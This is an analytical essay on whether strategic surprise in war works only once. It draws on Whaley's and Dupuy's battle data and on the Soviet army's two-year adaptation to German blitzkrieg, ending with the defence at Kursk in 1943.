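# Strategic surprise: does it work only once?

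## What is a strategic surprise, and why might it work only once?

A strategic surprise is an attack whose occurrence, timing, place or method the victim did not expect, on a scale that affects the course of a war. A tactical surprise catches an opponent that expects a war but is unready at the moment of attack. Commanders value both because they make large gains possible with few losses. But the victim also learns what the attacker can do and, if it survives, can prepare for the next attack. The idea that a surprise works only once is based on this drawback.

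In *Theory of Surprise*, the political scientist James Wirtz argues that surprise temporarily removes the opponent who would normally block the road, blow up the bridge and shoot back, so that how far a column gets depends mostly on how fast it can drive. A weak side can then try things that would be hopeless against an alert enemy. The strong side can usually win by attrition, so it has less reason to gamble, and if it learns of the weak side's plan, it tends to dismiss the plan as reckless. Wirtz takes this last point from the strategist Michael Handel, who argued that, paradoxically, the riskier a plan looks, the less risky it becomes, because the victim expects it less. But the effect is brief, and unless the first attack wins outright, the opponent starts fighting back.

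### Whether, when, where and how

In *Stratagem*, Barton Whaley (1969) gathered more than 160 military operations from 1914 to 1968 and classified them by scale as strategic or tactical. He expected surprise to work differently at the two levels but found no strong or consistent difference in its practice or effects. It is more useful to group surprises by what the victim got wrong. The table gives an example of each kind of mistake and its frequency among the 63 strategic and 45 tactical surprises that Whaley coded. The shares total more than 100% because a single attack can surprise in several ways.

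| What the victim misjudged | Example | Strategic | Tactical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack would come | Frederick the Great's invasion of Silesia in 1740 | 46% | 16% |
| When | Germany's attack in the west in May 1940, after postponements had discredited correct warnings | 73% | 56% |
| Where | The Normandy landing of 1944, while German divisions waited near Calais | 75% | 69% |
| How (in what strength) | China's entry into the Korean War in autumn 1950, with far more troops than American commanders had counted | 60% | 53% |
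| How (by what method) | Poison gas at Ypres in 1915 | 25% | 27% |

These mistakes can occur separately. The Taliban had good reason to expect an American attack in 2001, since Washington had announced its terms, but Wirtz thinks the way the campaign unfolded may still have surprised them.

The claim that a surprise works only once is most plausible for surprises of method, which are the rarest kind at the strategic level in Whaley's count. Defenders know about poison gas once it has been used against them, but knowing that the last attack came from the north on a Friday barely helps them predict where and when the next one will come. Definitions that mention only an unexpected time or place, like the one in Aljundi's *Strategic Surprise*, leave out surprises of method.

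The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War*, doubted that surprise achieves much at the level of whole wars and campaigns. Surprise needs secrecy and speed, and he thought large operations had little of either. An army took months to prepare for war, and anyone watching it fill depots and make long marches could guess the purpose. He thought surprise was therefore "much more at home" in tactics, where distances are short and a move takes a day or two, but that it also gains less there. He allowed exceptions, among them the invasion of Silesia and Napoleon's crossing of the Alps in 1800. He also thought the successes owed a good deal to luck. When Napoleon attacked Blücher's army in 1814, he did not know that it was spread over three days' march.

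Later evidence suggests that strategic surprise is more common than Clausewitz's "rarely" implies. Whaley guessed that half to two-thirds of all the largest operations since 1914, mostly the openings of wars, involved surprise, deception or both. This is only a guess, and deception does not always produce surprise. Clausewitz's doubts still matter to whether surprise can be repeated. If a first strategic surprise takes luck, many second attempts will fail for lack of it, even against a victim that has learned nothing.

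### What a surprise uses up

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that a double agent, a broken enemy code, a spy, a new weapon and a sudden departure from routine share one structure. Each is a surprise resource, meaning something that makes a surprise possible. Using one usually risks revealing it, so its holder must decide when to use it.

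Besides the resource, a surprise attack uses up the attacker's secret and the victim's false belief about what is coming. It also uses up the victim's unreadiness, since that belief has led the victim to put its forces in the wrong place or leave them off their guard. Often the attacker has also prepared some access in advance, such as troops hidden near a border, agents inside a ministry, or code inside a computer network. The secret, the false belief, the unreadiness and the access run out at very different speeds.

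The defender's unreadiness ends first. Once the bombs fall, everyone nearby knows that a war has begun, and gunners start looking for ammunition. This change can take only minutes or hours. At Pearl Harbor, by Wirtz's account, the first Japanese wave apparently lost few aircraft, but 29 had been lost by the time the second wave left about two hours later. Forces further from the attack may stay unready for longer, until orders and reinforcements reach them.

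Using prepared access often destroys it. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 could each attack only once. They were also few, and Wirtz notes that they could not hold an aircraft against determined passengers, but that sending more men into the United States would have raised the risk of discovery. An attacker who wants to repeat such an operation has to rebuild that access from scratch while the victim is watching. A double agent, by contrast, can keep his place after a successful lie if the enemy blames something else for the result.

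How quickly an attacker loses the secret behind a surprise depends on what the victim can see. Every survivor of a gas or tank attack knows what was used. In December 1914 Maurice Hankey, secretary of the British War Council, warned against trying out new devices in minor actions. Whaley repeats the advice, because the enemy learns as much from a small trial as from a large attack, while the attacker gains much less. When the attacker uses a broken code to ambush ships, the victim sees only the ambush and has to work out the cause. If it wrongly blames a spy, a patrol aircraft or bad luck, the attacker keeps the secret.

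The false belief can outlast the attack. Allied deception had convinced the German command that the main landing of 1944 would come at the Pas-de-Calais. According to Whaley, 19 German divisions kept waiting there until 66 days after the Normandy landing. The Germans had recovered from any shock on the beaches long before then. They knew exactly where the Allied troops were but still didn't recognize Normandy as the main landing.

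An attacker can also lose its secret and still achieve surprise, if the victim holds to its mistaken belief. Whaley found five cases in which an attacker's genuine plans fell into the victim's hands by accident, and four of the five victims took them for fakes. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Shock, learning and countermeasure

After the attack, the victim has to do three things. First, it has to recover from the shock by finding out which units still exist, getting orders through and fighting as one force again. Clausewitz thought the distinctive effect of surprise was this loss of unity, since every officer is suddenly left to his own judgment. Second, it has to learn which weapon was used, by which route, and which of its own mistakes helped the attacker. Third, it has to field a countermeasure, a change in equipment, tactics or organisation that reduces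 the effect of that method. The adaptation time runs from the first use of a method until countermeasures have removed most of its extra effect. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, makes a related point about the study of surprise in general, that dividing it into "before" and "after" is too crude for the way a surprise unfolds.

People can learn how a surprise attack works and counter it almost at once. On the morning of 11 September, three hijacked aircraft hit their targets. Passengers on the fourth heard by telephone what had probably been planned for them, and they fought back and stopped the hijackers from completing the mission. Fighting back required no equipment or permission.

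Most armies are in a worse position. Suppose a new tank appears that existing guns cannot stop. The crews facing it know this after the first engagement, and their headquarters may know within the week. But it takes months to design a better gun, build it, deliver it to units, and train them to use it. Armies can change tactics faster than equipment. In 1973, Israeli tank commanders adjusted to Egyptian anti-tank weapons before the war ended.

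Some victims of surprise never recover. In *On Flexibility*, the Israeli colonel Meir Finkel (2011) argued that attempts to predict the enemy's methods generally fail, and studied how armies recover under fire instead. Marcus (2014), reviewing *On Flexibility*, describes the scale Finkel used to grade these armies. At the highest level, an army recovers completely and finds a response that challenges the enemy in turn. At the next level, it neutralises the damage but poses no new challenge to the enemy. Below that, it only reduces the damage, and an army that cannot do even this has failed.

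Finkel applied the scale to seven cases and judged four of them successes. The successes included the German recoveries from the Soviet T-34 tank and from British chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. The failures were France against the German attack of 1940, Britain in its slow adjustment to German armour, and the Soviet army in Afghanistan, where rigid doctrine and centralised command kept units from acting on what they saw. Seven selected cases are not a basis for estimating how often armies recover, but the Afghan case suggests that time and experience do not automatically produce a countermeasure.

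Antulio Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, gives a broader reason for caution, which is that substantial change is hard for everyone. It cuts against military traditions, and a state that reshapes its forces to deal with one rival has to consider how this affects its position against the others. Echevarria argues that most of America's enemies had used guerrilla methods long before the United States showed its conventional strength in the Gulf War of 1991, contrary to a belief then popular in Washington that this strength was driving them to such methods. He is writing about replacing one whole way of war with another, which is a bigger job than answering a single weapon, so his argument applies best where the countermeasure would require an army to reorganise itself.

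### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that a method will surprise the same opponent only once. The weaker form is that each use lowers the value of the next, so a method may keep working for some time with diminishing returns.

One good counterexample would disprove the strong form of the claim. It would need the same attacker to use the same method on the same victim, and the victim must have understood the first attack. Military Strategy Magazine observes that Israel had produced a vast literature on its intelligence failure of 1973, yet Hamas still surprised it on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. This shows that a country surprised once will not necessarily stay alert, but it is weaker evidence against the strong form because the attacker and method were different and fifty years had passed.

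Whaley concluded that a small stock of familiar tricks is enough to produce "surprise after surprise", and that soldiers who insist on constant novelty are relying on common sense without evidence. One of these tricks is to let the enemy find false plans. In all five cases he knew of, the victim believed the documents. Two of them were British deceptions of German forces, at Alam Halfa in 1942 and before the landing in Sicily in 1943. This seems to count against the strong form of the claim that surprise works only once. But the repeat counts fully only if the Germans had discovered the first deception before they accepted the second set of papers, because a victim that never discovers it was tricked has no lesson to learn from.

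The weak form has the more obvious support. According to Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace*, Edward Luttwak's theory of strategy holds that a technical advance gives only a short-lived advantage, because opponents always counter it. The innovator then looks for a way round the counter. Refuting the weak form would require a series of uses in which the later ones gained as much as the earlier ones, against a victim that knew the method.

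Repetition can even help the attacker. In Whaley's data, attackers achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 operations (85%) where false alarms had dulled the victim's response to warnings, and in 85 of the other 143 (59%). Whaley called his figures on false alarms crude, and they include only 20 such operations. A false alarm is also not a use of the method, since it hurts nobody and gives the victim no reason to build a countermeasure. Still, the figures suggest that experience can leave a victim less prepared.

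Falling gains would not prove the weak form by themselves either, because an offensive slows down when the attacker runs short of fuel and trained men, even if the defender has learned nothing. Two kinds of evidence would help to tell these causes apart. The first is a countermeasure that was introduced at a known date, soon before the method lost its effect. The second is a later attack on an opponent that has never met the method. If the attacker is the same and no stronger than before, and the method works as well as it did the first time, the earlier decline probably came from the first victim's learning.

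## How much does surprise gain, and how long does the gain last?

Three researchers have tried to measure the advantage of surprise by comparing many battles: Whaley in the 1960s, the American military historian Trevor Dupuy from the 1970s, and Christopher Lawrence, who later became president of the institute that carries on Dupuy's work. All three found that surprise helps the side that achieves it, but they measured different things, and only Dupuy gave a figure for how fast the advantage declines.

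### Casualties and success in Whaley's operations

Whaley studied 168 operations from sixteen wars. Of these, 68 are strategic operations that involved surprise or deception, and he believed they were nearly all such cases since 1914. Another 47 are tactical examples, and the other 53, in which he found neither surprise nor deception, serve as a comparison group. He counted an operation as a surprise if the victim had not predicted it, and graded the surprise from 0 to 5 by how many of his five kinds of misjudgement the victim had made.

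In the 87 surprise operations with usable figures, the defender lost an average of 14.5 men for every man the attacker lost, counting prisoners. In the 51 operations without surprise, the defender lost 1.7. The first figure is misleading because Whaley averaged the ratios of individual operations, so a few mass surrenders pull it up. When he removed the most extreme tenth of the operations, the averages fell to 5.3 with surprise and 1.1 without. This roughly fivefold difference is the better estimate from his data.

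The table combines these trimmed casualty figures with his comparison of each result against what the attacking commander had hoped to achieve.

| Things the victim misjudged | Operations | Attacker defeated | Attacker met or beat its goals | Victim's losses per attacker lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59% | 17% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 16 | 25% | 63% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 42 | 12% | 67% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 29 | 0% | 79% | 5.4 |
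| 4 | 16 | 6% | 63% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 80% | 11.5 |

Attackers who achieved any surprise met or beat their goals in 75 of 108 operations (69%), compared with 10 of 59 (17%) without surprise. The pattern becomes uneven when the victim makes more than two mistakes, and the last row of the table contains only five operations, so the table is weak evidence that more complete surprise keeps adding to the gain.

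Superior numbers do not explain the gap. In the operations after 1918, attackers with surprise had on average about 1.2 men for every defender, and attackers without it had about 1.1. Yet attackers with surprise met or beat their goals in 46 of 67 operations, compared with only 5 of 34 for those without it. Surprise did not guarantee success. At Tanga in East Africa in 1914, British forces had both surprise and a huge advantage in numbers, but by Whaley's account they failed to exploit either.

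When attackers combined surprise with deception, the victim lost 6.3 men for each attacker lost, compared with only 2.0 when they achieved surprise without deception. Perhaps deception makes the surprise deeper. But commanders who use deception may also be better at everything else, and Whaley conceded that they could all have a "winning" personality. If that explains the difference, an ordinary commander should expect a gain closer to twofold than fivefold.

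### Dupuy's three-day multiplier

Whaley's figures cover whole operations, so they can't show how the advantage changed from day to day, but Dupuy built a model that does. It starts from the forces on each side and adjusts their combat power for the conditions of the battle, including surprise. Dupuy thought surprise makes the side that achieves it more mobile and less vulnerable, and makes the other side more vulnerable (Woodford 2017, *Human Factors In Warfare*). A defender can also achieve surprise, most often by an ambush.

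According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016), the analyst using the model judges whether a surprise was complete, substantial or minor. In the simplified version that Dupuy published in 1990, complete surprise multiplies combat power by 2.20 and minor surprise by 1.10. The effect lasts three days and declines by one-third each day.

Suppose that 10,000 attackers completely surprise 15,000 equally capable defenders, and that terrain, fortifications and losses have no effect. The multiplier of 2.20 gives the attackers a bonus of 1.20 times their normal strength. If the bonus falls each day by 0.40, a third of its original size, it is gone on the fourth day.

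| Day | Multiplier | Attackers' effective strength | Ratio to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 22,000 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 18,000 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 14,000 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 0.67 |

The attackers are stronger for two days, and the rest of the battle depends on what they do in that time. If they kill or capture 6,000 defenders and lose 1,000 men, the fourth day begins with 9,000 on each side. The surprise has worn off, but it has turned a badly outnumbered force into an equal one. If 6,000 fresh defenders then arrive, the attackers are as badly outnumbered as they would have been without surprise, and have to hold whatever ground they took.

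These values are one experienced historian's estimate. Dupuy compared the results of real battles with those his model predicted, then judged how much of the difference to attribute to surprise. The Dupuy Institute acknowledges that he never checked the values against his data. If the side that achieved surprise also had better officers, and the model didn't account for this, the multiplier may include some of their effect.

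Even if the three days are right, they apply only to the victim's unreadiness in battle, not to false beliefs like the one that held German divisions near Calais. Whaley estimated that Allied deception also kept 16 to 18 German divisions in Norway for some 29 months, waiting for an invasion that never came. He subtracted the six to eight divisions that Germany might have needed there anyway, and put the waste at the equivalent of about 24 divisions standing idle for a year. The number he subtracted is a guess, and a larger one would lower his estimate of the waste.

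Dupuy's multiplier also does not account for whether the victim has learned the attacker's method. If the same attacker surprises the same victim again a month later, the analyst can enter another complete surprise, and the multiplier starts again at 2.20. So the three-day decline is not evidence that a method works only once.

In 2004 Dupuy's institute studied the subject again for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, examining how much a side gains from knowing more than its opponent or having better information, and how both relate to surprise. Lawrence described the results in *War by Numbers* (2017). According to Woodford's summary in *Dupuy's Verities* (2019), both kinds of knowledge increased combat power, though perhaps by less than earlier writers had implied, and surprise increased it by more. Knowledge seemed to help a side mainly by keeping it from being surprised, and less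 by helping it surprise its opponent. If this is right, a victim that improves its intelligence after a first attack should become harder to surprise, but not much better at surprising others. Woodford calls the results tentative, however, and by 2019 nobody had paid for a follow-up.

### Winning the opening and losing the war

Whaley judged each operation by its own goals, so an attacker that got everything it wanted in the first week counts as successful even if its country surrendered four years later. Germany surprised Norway, France, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, and Japan surprised the United States, yet both attackers lost the war. North Korea overran most of the South in the summer of 1950 but had lost almost all of it by the autumn. In the best-known counterexample, Israel attacked in 1967 and won the war in six days.

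A favourable casualty ratio doesn't decide who wins a long war either. By the estimates Whaley used, 3 to 3.5 million German soldiers and perhaps 12 to 13.6 million Soviet soldiers died on the Eastern Front in the Second World War. Later estimates make the ratio less lopsided, but it still favours Germany. The Soviet Union could replace its losses for longer than Germany could.

Whether a brief advantage wins a war depends largely on what the victim has left when the advantage ends. Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940, so its army had no time to recover. The Soviet Union lost whole armies in 1941, but it had reserves, factories and a lot of territory that the first attack couldn't reach. Against an opponent that large, an attacker needs either further surprises or enough ordinary strength to win without them.

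### What inflates the estimates

The most serious problem is hindsight. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley wrote that he had treated very unequal casualties, and results far from what the commanders expected, as clues that surprise or deception had been present. But he also attributed unequal casualties and unexpected success to surprise. Even if he checked every clue against other evidence, he was more likely to find surprise where the attacker had won easily, which inflates his estimates. The historical record probably has the same bias, because a beaten general has a reason to say he was surprised, while a general who repels an unexpected attack has less reason to dwell on it. Randomly mislabeling battles would have the opposite effect, shrinking the measured gain by making the battles recorded as with and without surprise more alike.

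Differences in ability also inflate the estimates. A well-trained army is better at hiding its preparations and at fighting, and a badly led victim is easier to surprise and to beat. But weak attackers have the most reason to gamble on surprise, which lowers the estimates. This effect is probably small in Whaley's data, where attackers with and without surprise had similar advantages in numbers.

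The estimated gain from surprise also depends on which battles are compared. In Whaley's data, 59% of attackers without surprise were defeated. The trench battles of the First World War don't seem to explain the gap between attackers with and without surprise, since it is nearly as wide within that war as after it. A US Army database of 260 battles from 1937 to 1982 shows a much smaller gap. Against defenders in hasty, prepared or fortified positions, attackers succeeded in about 68% of battles without surprise and about 71% with it. Only 34 of these battles involved surprise by the attacker, so the true difference could easily be 15 percentage points, but it seems very unlikely to be near the 52 points in Whaley's data.

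The results differ partly because the Army's analysts judged a force by whether it accomplished its mission, while Whaley judged it by whether it met its commander's hopes. Most of the battles the Army's analysts studied also took place in wars already under way, where the defenders expected to fight, so they are poor evidence about surprise at the start of a war. Still, the comparison suggests that Whaley's cases without surprise include an unusually large share of failed attacks, which would make surprise look more valuable than it is.

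Failed attempts at surprise are the hardest cases to find. An attacker who loses the secret may call off the operation, leaving no battle to count. Whaley recorded 74 operations in which deception accompanied surprise and only 10 in which an attacker tried deception without achieving surprise. He found his cases by searching the literature for known examples, which tends to turn up successes. *Military Deception in Focus* reports deception in only 30–53% of operations in a random sample of 40 historical battles, compared with earlier estimates of over 80%.

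Leaving out failed attempts at surprise need not distort estimates of how much achieving surprise helps, but it inflates estimates of how much attempting it helps. Whaley found that attackers met their goals 69% of the time with surprise and 17% without it. If attempts achieve surprise as often as in the recorded cases, 74 out of 84, an attacker who relies on deception should meet its goals about 63% of the time. If only half of all attempts achieve surprise, the figure drops to 43%.

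## How did Germany's opponents learn to counter blitzkrieg?

Blitzkrieg, German for "lightning war", usually refers to attacks in which Germany broke through a narrow stretch of front with tanks and aircraft, then drove far behind it before the defender could react. Germany attacked in roughly this way every year from 1939 to 1943. The Soviet army faced the offensives of 1941, 1942 and 1943, and its records show in detail how it learned to stop them.

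### The breakthrough of May 1940

Germany attacked France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on 10 May 1940. The best Allied armies moved north to meet what looked like the main attack, some to the Dyle river in Belgium and others towards Breda in the Netherlands. HistoryNet likens the northern attack to a matador's cloak. According to Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2005), the Germans dropped airborne troops in the north mainly to distract the Allies from Sedan, a French town on the Meuse.

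Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions were driving through the Ardennes, a hilly forest where the French did not expect a fast attack and had posted some of their weaker divisions. General Heinz Guderian's corps reached the Meuse at Sedan on 12 May. The next day German aircraft bombed the French positions for hours, and infantry and engineers crossed the river in rubber boats. The engineers built a bridge overnight and the tanks followed. By 20 May the leading units had reached the Channel coast, about 250 km away, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

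The Allies also had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the Germans combined them in a new way. A German armoured division had its own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, and its commander could redirect it by radio while it was moving. Bombers did much of the work of heavy artillery, so the attackers did not have to wait at the river for their guns to catch up. The French had expected them to wait. Several armoured corps also worked together under one headquarters. The US War Department's *The German Armored Army* describes this armoured group as the instrument of strategic action, roughly equal in rank to a field army.

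Lloyd Clark judged French tanks superior to German ones. *Blitzkrieg*, a review of his history in the New York Journal of Books, blames the French for dividing their tanks up to support infantry and says that concentrated French armour could have seriously disrupted the German advance on several occasions. France did have six armoured or mechanised divisions in May 1940, but the three most experienced had gone north with the armies that the Germans wanted to trap, and the other three were only a few months old. The French also reacted too slowly to use what they had. Showalter (2017) argues that the Germans kept adjusting to events while the French and their allies were still trying to work out what was happening.

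### How much of it was doctrine?

If Germany had a settled doctrine of blitzkrieg, its opponents could in principle have studied it beforehand. Frieser came to reject the view that the Germans had planned the campaign as a blitzkrieg from the start, though he believed it when he began his research and almost all of the roughly 1,500 books and essays he analysed maintained it. His American publisher, the U.S. Naval Institute, summarises his argument as follows: German victory was not inevitable, and the execution, partly planned and partly improvised, decided it.

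General Erich von Manstein had proposed the thrust through the Ardennes, and the high command adopted it after a long dispute. But the Germans had not agreed what the tanks should do after crossing the Meuse. Many senior officers wanted them to wait for the infantry, which was days behind. On 17 May Guderian's superiors ordered him to halt, but he used permission for a "reconnaissance in force" to keep advancing. Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, who ran supply for one of the armoured divisions at Sedan, later described the operation as improvised, with no instructions.

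Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* objects that Guderian's dash produced exactly the result Manstein had planned, so nobody can dismiss the plan as a reckless gamble that happened to succeed. This is fair about the route and the aim, but it does not show that the high command had planned the speed of the advance. Richardson's view in *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940* is closer to Frieser's. He measured the campaign against modern definitions of operational art, the skill of linking battles into a campaign, and concluded that the campaign was not a major breakthrough.

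The French could have foreseen an attack through the Ardennes, and some of their officers had warned of one. The speed of the German advance was much harder to foresee, because the German generals were still arguing about it during the battle. After the victory, the German command treated that speed as normal and planned the invasion of the Soviet Union around it.

### The example of Poland

Germany used its armoured divisions in Poland in September 1939, eight months before it attacked France. French officers in Poland reported on how German tanks and aircraft worked together, and the French army formed its first two heavy armoured divisions in January 1940.

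The French high command still saw little reason to rethink its defence, because it could explain the Polish defeat in other ways. Poland had a long, open frontier, and Germany attacked it from three sides before it had finished mobilising. The Soviet Union then invaded from the east. France had a shorter front, concrete fortifications along part of it, a much larger army and a British ally beside it. These real differences made it hard to tell how much of Germany's success was due to its method and how much to Polish weakness.

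The campaign in Poland also gave the French only a partial preview. The Germans had used no armoured formation larger than a corps there, and the French could not have learned from the campaign where the next attack would come. Even a French general who fully understood the method could have sent his reserves to Belgium.

The fall of France gave the Soviet Union a second example to learn from. The Soviets had broken up their large tank corps in late 1939, and in the summer of 1940 they began to build new ones. But copying the German means of attack did little to prepare Soviet troops to face such an attack. Soviet theorists had worked on a similar idea, "deep battle", since the late 1920s, so ignorance was not their main problem. Glantz (1986), in *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943*, notes that the Soviet field regulations of 1936 gave defence only about 20 of their 300 pages and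 treated it as a temporary measure until the offensive could resume.

### The same method in 1941

The success of Germany's surprise attack at Sedan depended on where the Allies had put their troops. The thrust to the Channel trapped the Allied armies only because their best divisions had gone north, and once the Germans had destroyed or driven out those divisions, no Allied force was left to trap in the same way. In December 1944 Germany surprised the Americans with another attack through the Ardennes, but the American army was a different opponent, with enough reserves to close the gap.

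The method worked in more than one place. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, its armoured groups reached Minsk, about 300 km from the frontier, in six days and trapped several Soviet armies west of the city. They trapped larger forces at Kiev in September and at Vyazma and Bryansk in October. The Germans counted more than 600,000 prisoners at Kiev and more than 600,000 at Vyazma and Bryansk combined.

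By October the Soviet command had been watching armoured encirclements for more than three months, yet they still worked. This is strong evidence against the claim that a method works only once against the same opponent. It also shows that surprise was only part of the method's value. Before the disaster at Kiev, Stalin's generals warned him of the danger and asked to withdraw, but he refused. His armies were encircled as their commanders had foreseen, because they were too weak to hold their positions and were not allowed to retreat.

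Soviet divisions in 1941 had little chance of stopping an armoured attack. Glantz describes understrength divisions holding 14–20 km of front each, in a single line only 3–5 km deep. Their strongpoints often did not connect, and the defenders covered few of the gaps with fire. German tanks drove through the gaps and cut the defenders off from their headquarters. Soviet commanders made this worse by sending their tanks into counterattacks in small groups, straight from the march and without proper reconnaissance.

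### Two years of learning

Soviet defences began to improve within months of the German invasion. In November 1941 divisions narrowed their sectors, and troops began to join separate rifle pits into continuous trenches so they could move under fire. During 1942 they built networks of antitank strongpoints and kept more units in a second line. New regulations that year accepted defence as a normal part of war and required it to be deep, stubborn, active and antitank. But the army could not meet all of these conditions until mid-1943, when it had enough guns, mines and trained officers.

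The table shows the change, using figures from Glantz for everything except the antitank guns at Kursk. Those figures come from *Mine and Countermine Operations in the Battle of Kursk* (Remson and Anderson, 2000) and cover the three Soviet armies that took the main German attacks.

| Date | Depth of defence | Guns and mortars per km | Antitank guns per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1941 | 3–5 km (division) | 3 | Almost none |
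| Late 1942 | About 5 km (division) | 20 | 2–5 |
| July 1943, at Kursk | 15–20 km (corps) | 18–30 | 9–24 |

By this measure, most of the growth in the ordinary density of guns and mortars had occurred by late 1942. The biggest changes after that were in the depth of defences and in antitank weapons. In the winter of 1942–43 Soviet divisions still had one shallow defensive belt and few antitank guns, and in February and March Manstein's armoured counteroffensive defeated them and retook Kharkov.

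In November 1942 the Soviet General Staff set up a system for collecting and analysing combat experience. In April 1943 it used the results to issue instructions on field defences, including trench systems, antitank positions and how to combine them. By then mud had stopped large operations, and the armies around Kursk had three months to dig and train.

### How the defence at Kursk worked

In the spring of 1943 the Soviet front bulged westward around the city of Kursk, forming a salient about 265 km from north to south and 120 km deep. The Germans planned to attack its base from the north and south at once, meet near the city and trap the Soviet forces inside. Marshal Georgy Zhukov predicted this on 8 April, a week before Hitler issued his first planning order. The Soviets also received reports from British codebreaking and from a spy network in Switzerland. Remson and Anderson doubt that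 the Soviets needed these reports, since the double envelopment was the Germans' favourite manoeuvre and the salient was the obvious place for it.

Hitler then postponed the attack several times, largely to wait for more of his new heavy tanks. The Soviets had two false alarms before they received a correct warning on 2 July. On the evening of 4 July they captured a German engineer who was clearing mines, and he told them the hour of the attack. But they expected the stronger blow in the north, and it came in the south.

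At Kursk, the Soviets built eight defensive belts with a total depth of about 250 km. The first two formed the main fighting zone, and the second lay far enough behind the first that the Germans would have to regroup and bring their artillery forward before attacking it. German troops who broke through the first belt faced another set of trenches, held by fresh troops and some of the first belt's survivors, whereas breakthroughs in 1941 had usually led to open country.

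Within these belts the Soviets built antitank strongpoints on the likely tank routes. A division had nine to twelve strongpoints, each usually with four to six antitank guns, six to nine antitank rifles and several machine guns. Heavier artillery fired on the German infantry to separate it from the tanks, which then had to face the hidden guns alone. In the northern sector where the Soviets expected the main attack, they had 92 guns and mortars per kilometre of front, compared with 7–11 in front of Moscow in October 1941.

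Mines held the tanks still while the guns fired at them. Before the battle the Soviets laid about 940,000 in the first three belts, an average of 1,500 antitank and 1,700 antipersonnel mines per kilometre of front. Once the Germans attacked, small engineer detachments drove ahead of the advancing troops to lay more. The Germans could scout the first minefields, but a route that was clear in the evening might be mined by morning. On the second day one German corps wrote in its war diary that the use of its entire tank force depended on how fast its engineers could clear mines.

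Glantz follows the 78th Guards Rifle Division through the battle. It had 7,854 men on a front of 12 km when two German armoured divisions with almost 300 tanks attacked it on 5 July and broke its forward positions. The next day a third armoured division joined the attack, and the Germans surrounded two of the Soviet division's regiments, whose remnants escaped at night. The division probably lost about 40% of its men. But in those two days a second Soviet division took over the fight behind it, and Soviet commanders brought up four more behind that one. The German corps arrived too late to help in the decisive fighting further north.

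Two tank armies stood behind the infantry, and a strategic reserve of more than 500,000 men and about 1,500 tanks was stationed east of the salient. The Germans knew of a reserve there but not how large it was or how quickly it could arrive, so the defender also achieved surprise at Kursk.

Remson and Anderson estimate that the Germans needed to advance about 20 km a day from each side to close the trap before Soviet reserves could stop them. In the north they advanced between 2 and 12 km in a week. In the south, one corps gained 15 km on the first day, but its neighbour gained only 5–6 km. The southern force eventually broke through the first two belts in two sectors, and through the third at a single point near Prokhorovka, about 30 km behind the original front. On 12 July a fresh Soviet tank army attacked there. It lost more tanks than the Germans did, but the Germans got no further towards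 Kursk. The same day the Soviets opened an offensive in the north that threatened the rear of the German army there, and Hitler soon ended the operation.

Soviet claims about German losses should be read with caution. The commander of that tank army reported destroying 350 German tanks on 12 July, but the corps opposite him had reported only 211 fit for action the day before. The distances are better evidence, because both sides recorded where the front was.

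### Numbers, losses and intelligence

Numbers as well as learning helped the Soviets stop the German attack at Kursk in 1943. About 1.3 million Soviet troops with 3,500 tanks and self-propelled guns faced 900,000 Germans with 2,700. Including the strategic reserve, the Soviet advantage was about two to one in men and slightly less in tanks. This let the Soviets build a defence that a smaller army could not have manned. But superior numbers alone were not enough to stop an armoured attack. In June 1941 the Soviet army had several times as many tanks as the invaders, and its front collapsed.

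*The Roots of Soviet Victory* (Howard, 2003) compares the Soviet winter campaign that ended in defeat in March 1943 with the victorious summer campaign that began at Kursk. The senior commanders, the balance of forces and much of the ground were roughly the same in both, which is evidence against numbers as the main cause of the different results. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning, because in the winter Manstein caught Soviet armies strung out at the end of a long advance, while in July they were waiting in trenches.

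German losses are a stronger rival explanation. In the first half of 1943 the German army shrank by about 100,000 men while the Soviet army grew by a million. Most German infantry divisions had fallen from nine battalions to six, so in the south two armoured divisions spent days protecting flanks, a job that infantry would normally have done. But the attacking force was still strong. It had more tanks and assault guns than Germany had used against France and its allies in 1940, its crews had spent the spring training, and a few hundred of its tanks outclassed anything the Soviets had. German losses explain why Hitler attacked one salient instead of a whole front and could not replace the tanks that the attack used up. They explain less well why fresh armoured divisions took days to cross ground that they would once have crossed in an afternoon.

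A shortage of fuel was probably the least important factor at Kursk, where the furthest German units were only about 30 km beyond their starting lines. It had slowed the German advance into the Caucasus in 1942, but there the tanks were hundreds of kilometres ahead of their railheads.

This defence depended on foreknowledge, because the Soviets could not have laid 1,500 antitank mines per kilometre along the whole Eastern Front. They also needed the three months that Hitler gave them. Stalin had been warned at Kiev as well, but his troops there had nothing like the same defences. By 1943 the army knew how to use such a warning and had the guns and mines it needed.

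Defenders seem to have needed knowledge, equipment and warning together, and they could lose the warning at any time. In June 1944, the German army understood armoured breakthroughs as well as any other, but its commanders expected the main Soviet summer offensive further south and had moved most of their tanks there. The Soviets attacked in Belarus instead and destroyed most of an army group within weeks. Countermeasures had ended Germany's success with blitzkrieg, but the method still worked for an attacker that had superior strength and hid where it would strike.

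### The time and the cost

The Soviet army first met blitzkrieg on 22 June 1941 and first stopped a major German offensive near its starting line between 5 and 12 July 1943, so adapting took slightly over two years. This figure overstates how long learning took, because the army had the right regulations about a year before July 1943 and spent much of the remaining time acquiring the means to follow them. The figure also comes from one well-prepared place, and a Soviet army with a thin front and no warning might still have broken in July 1943.

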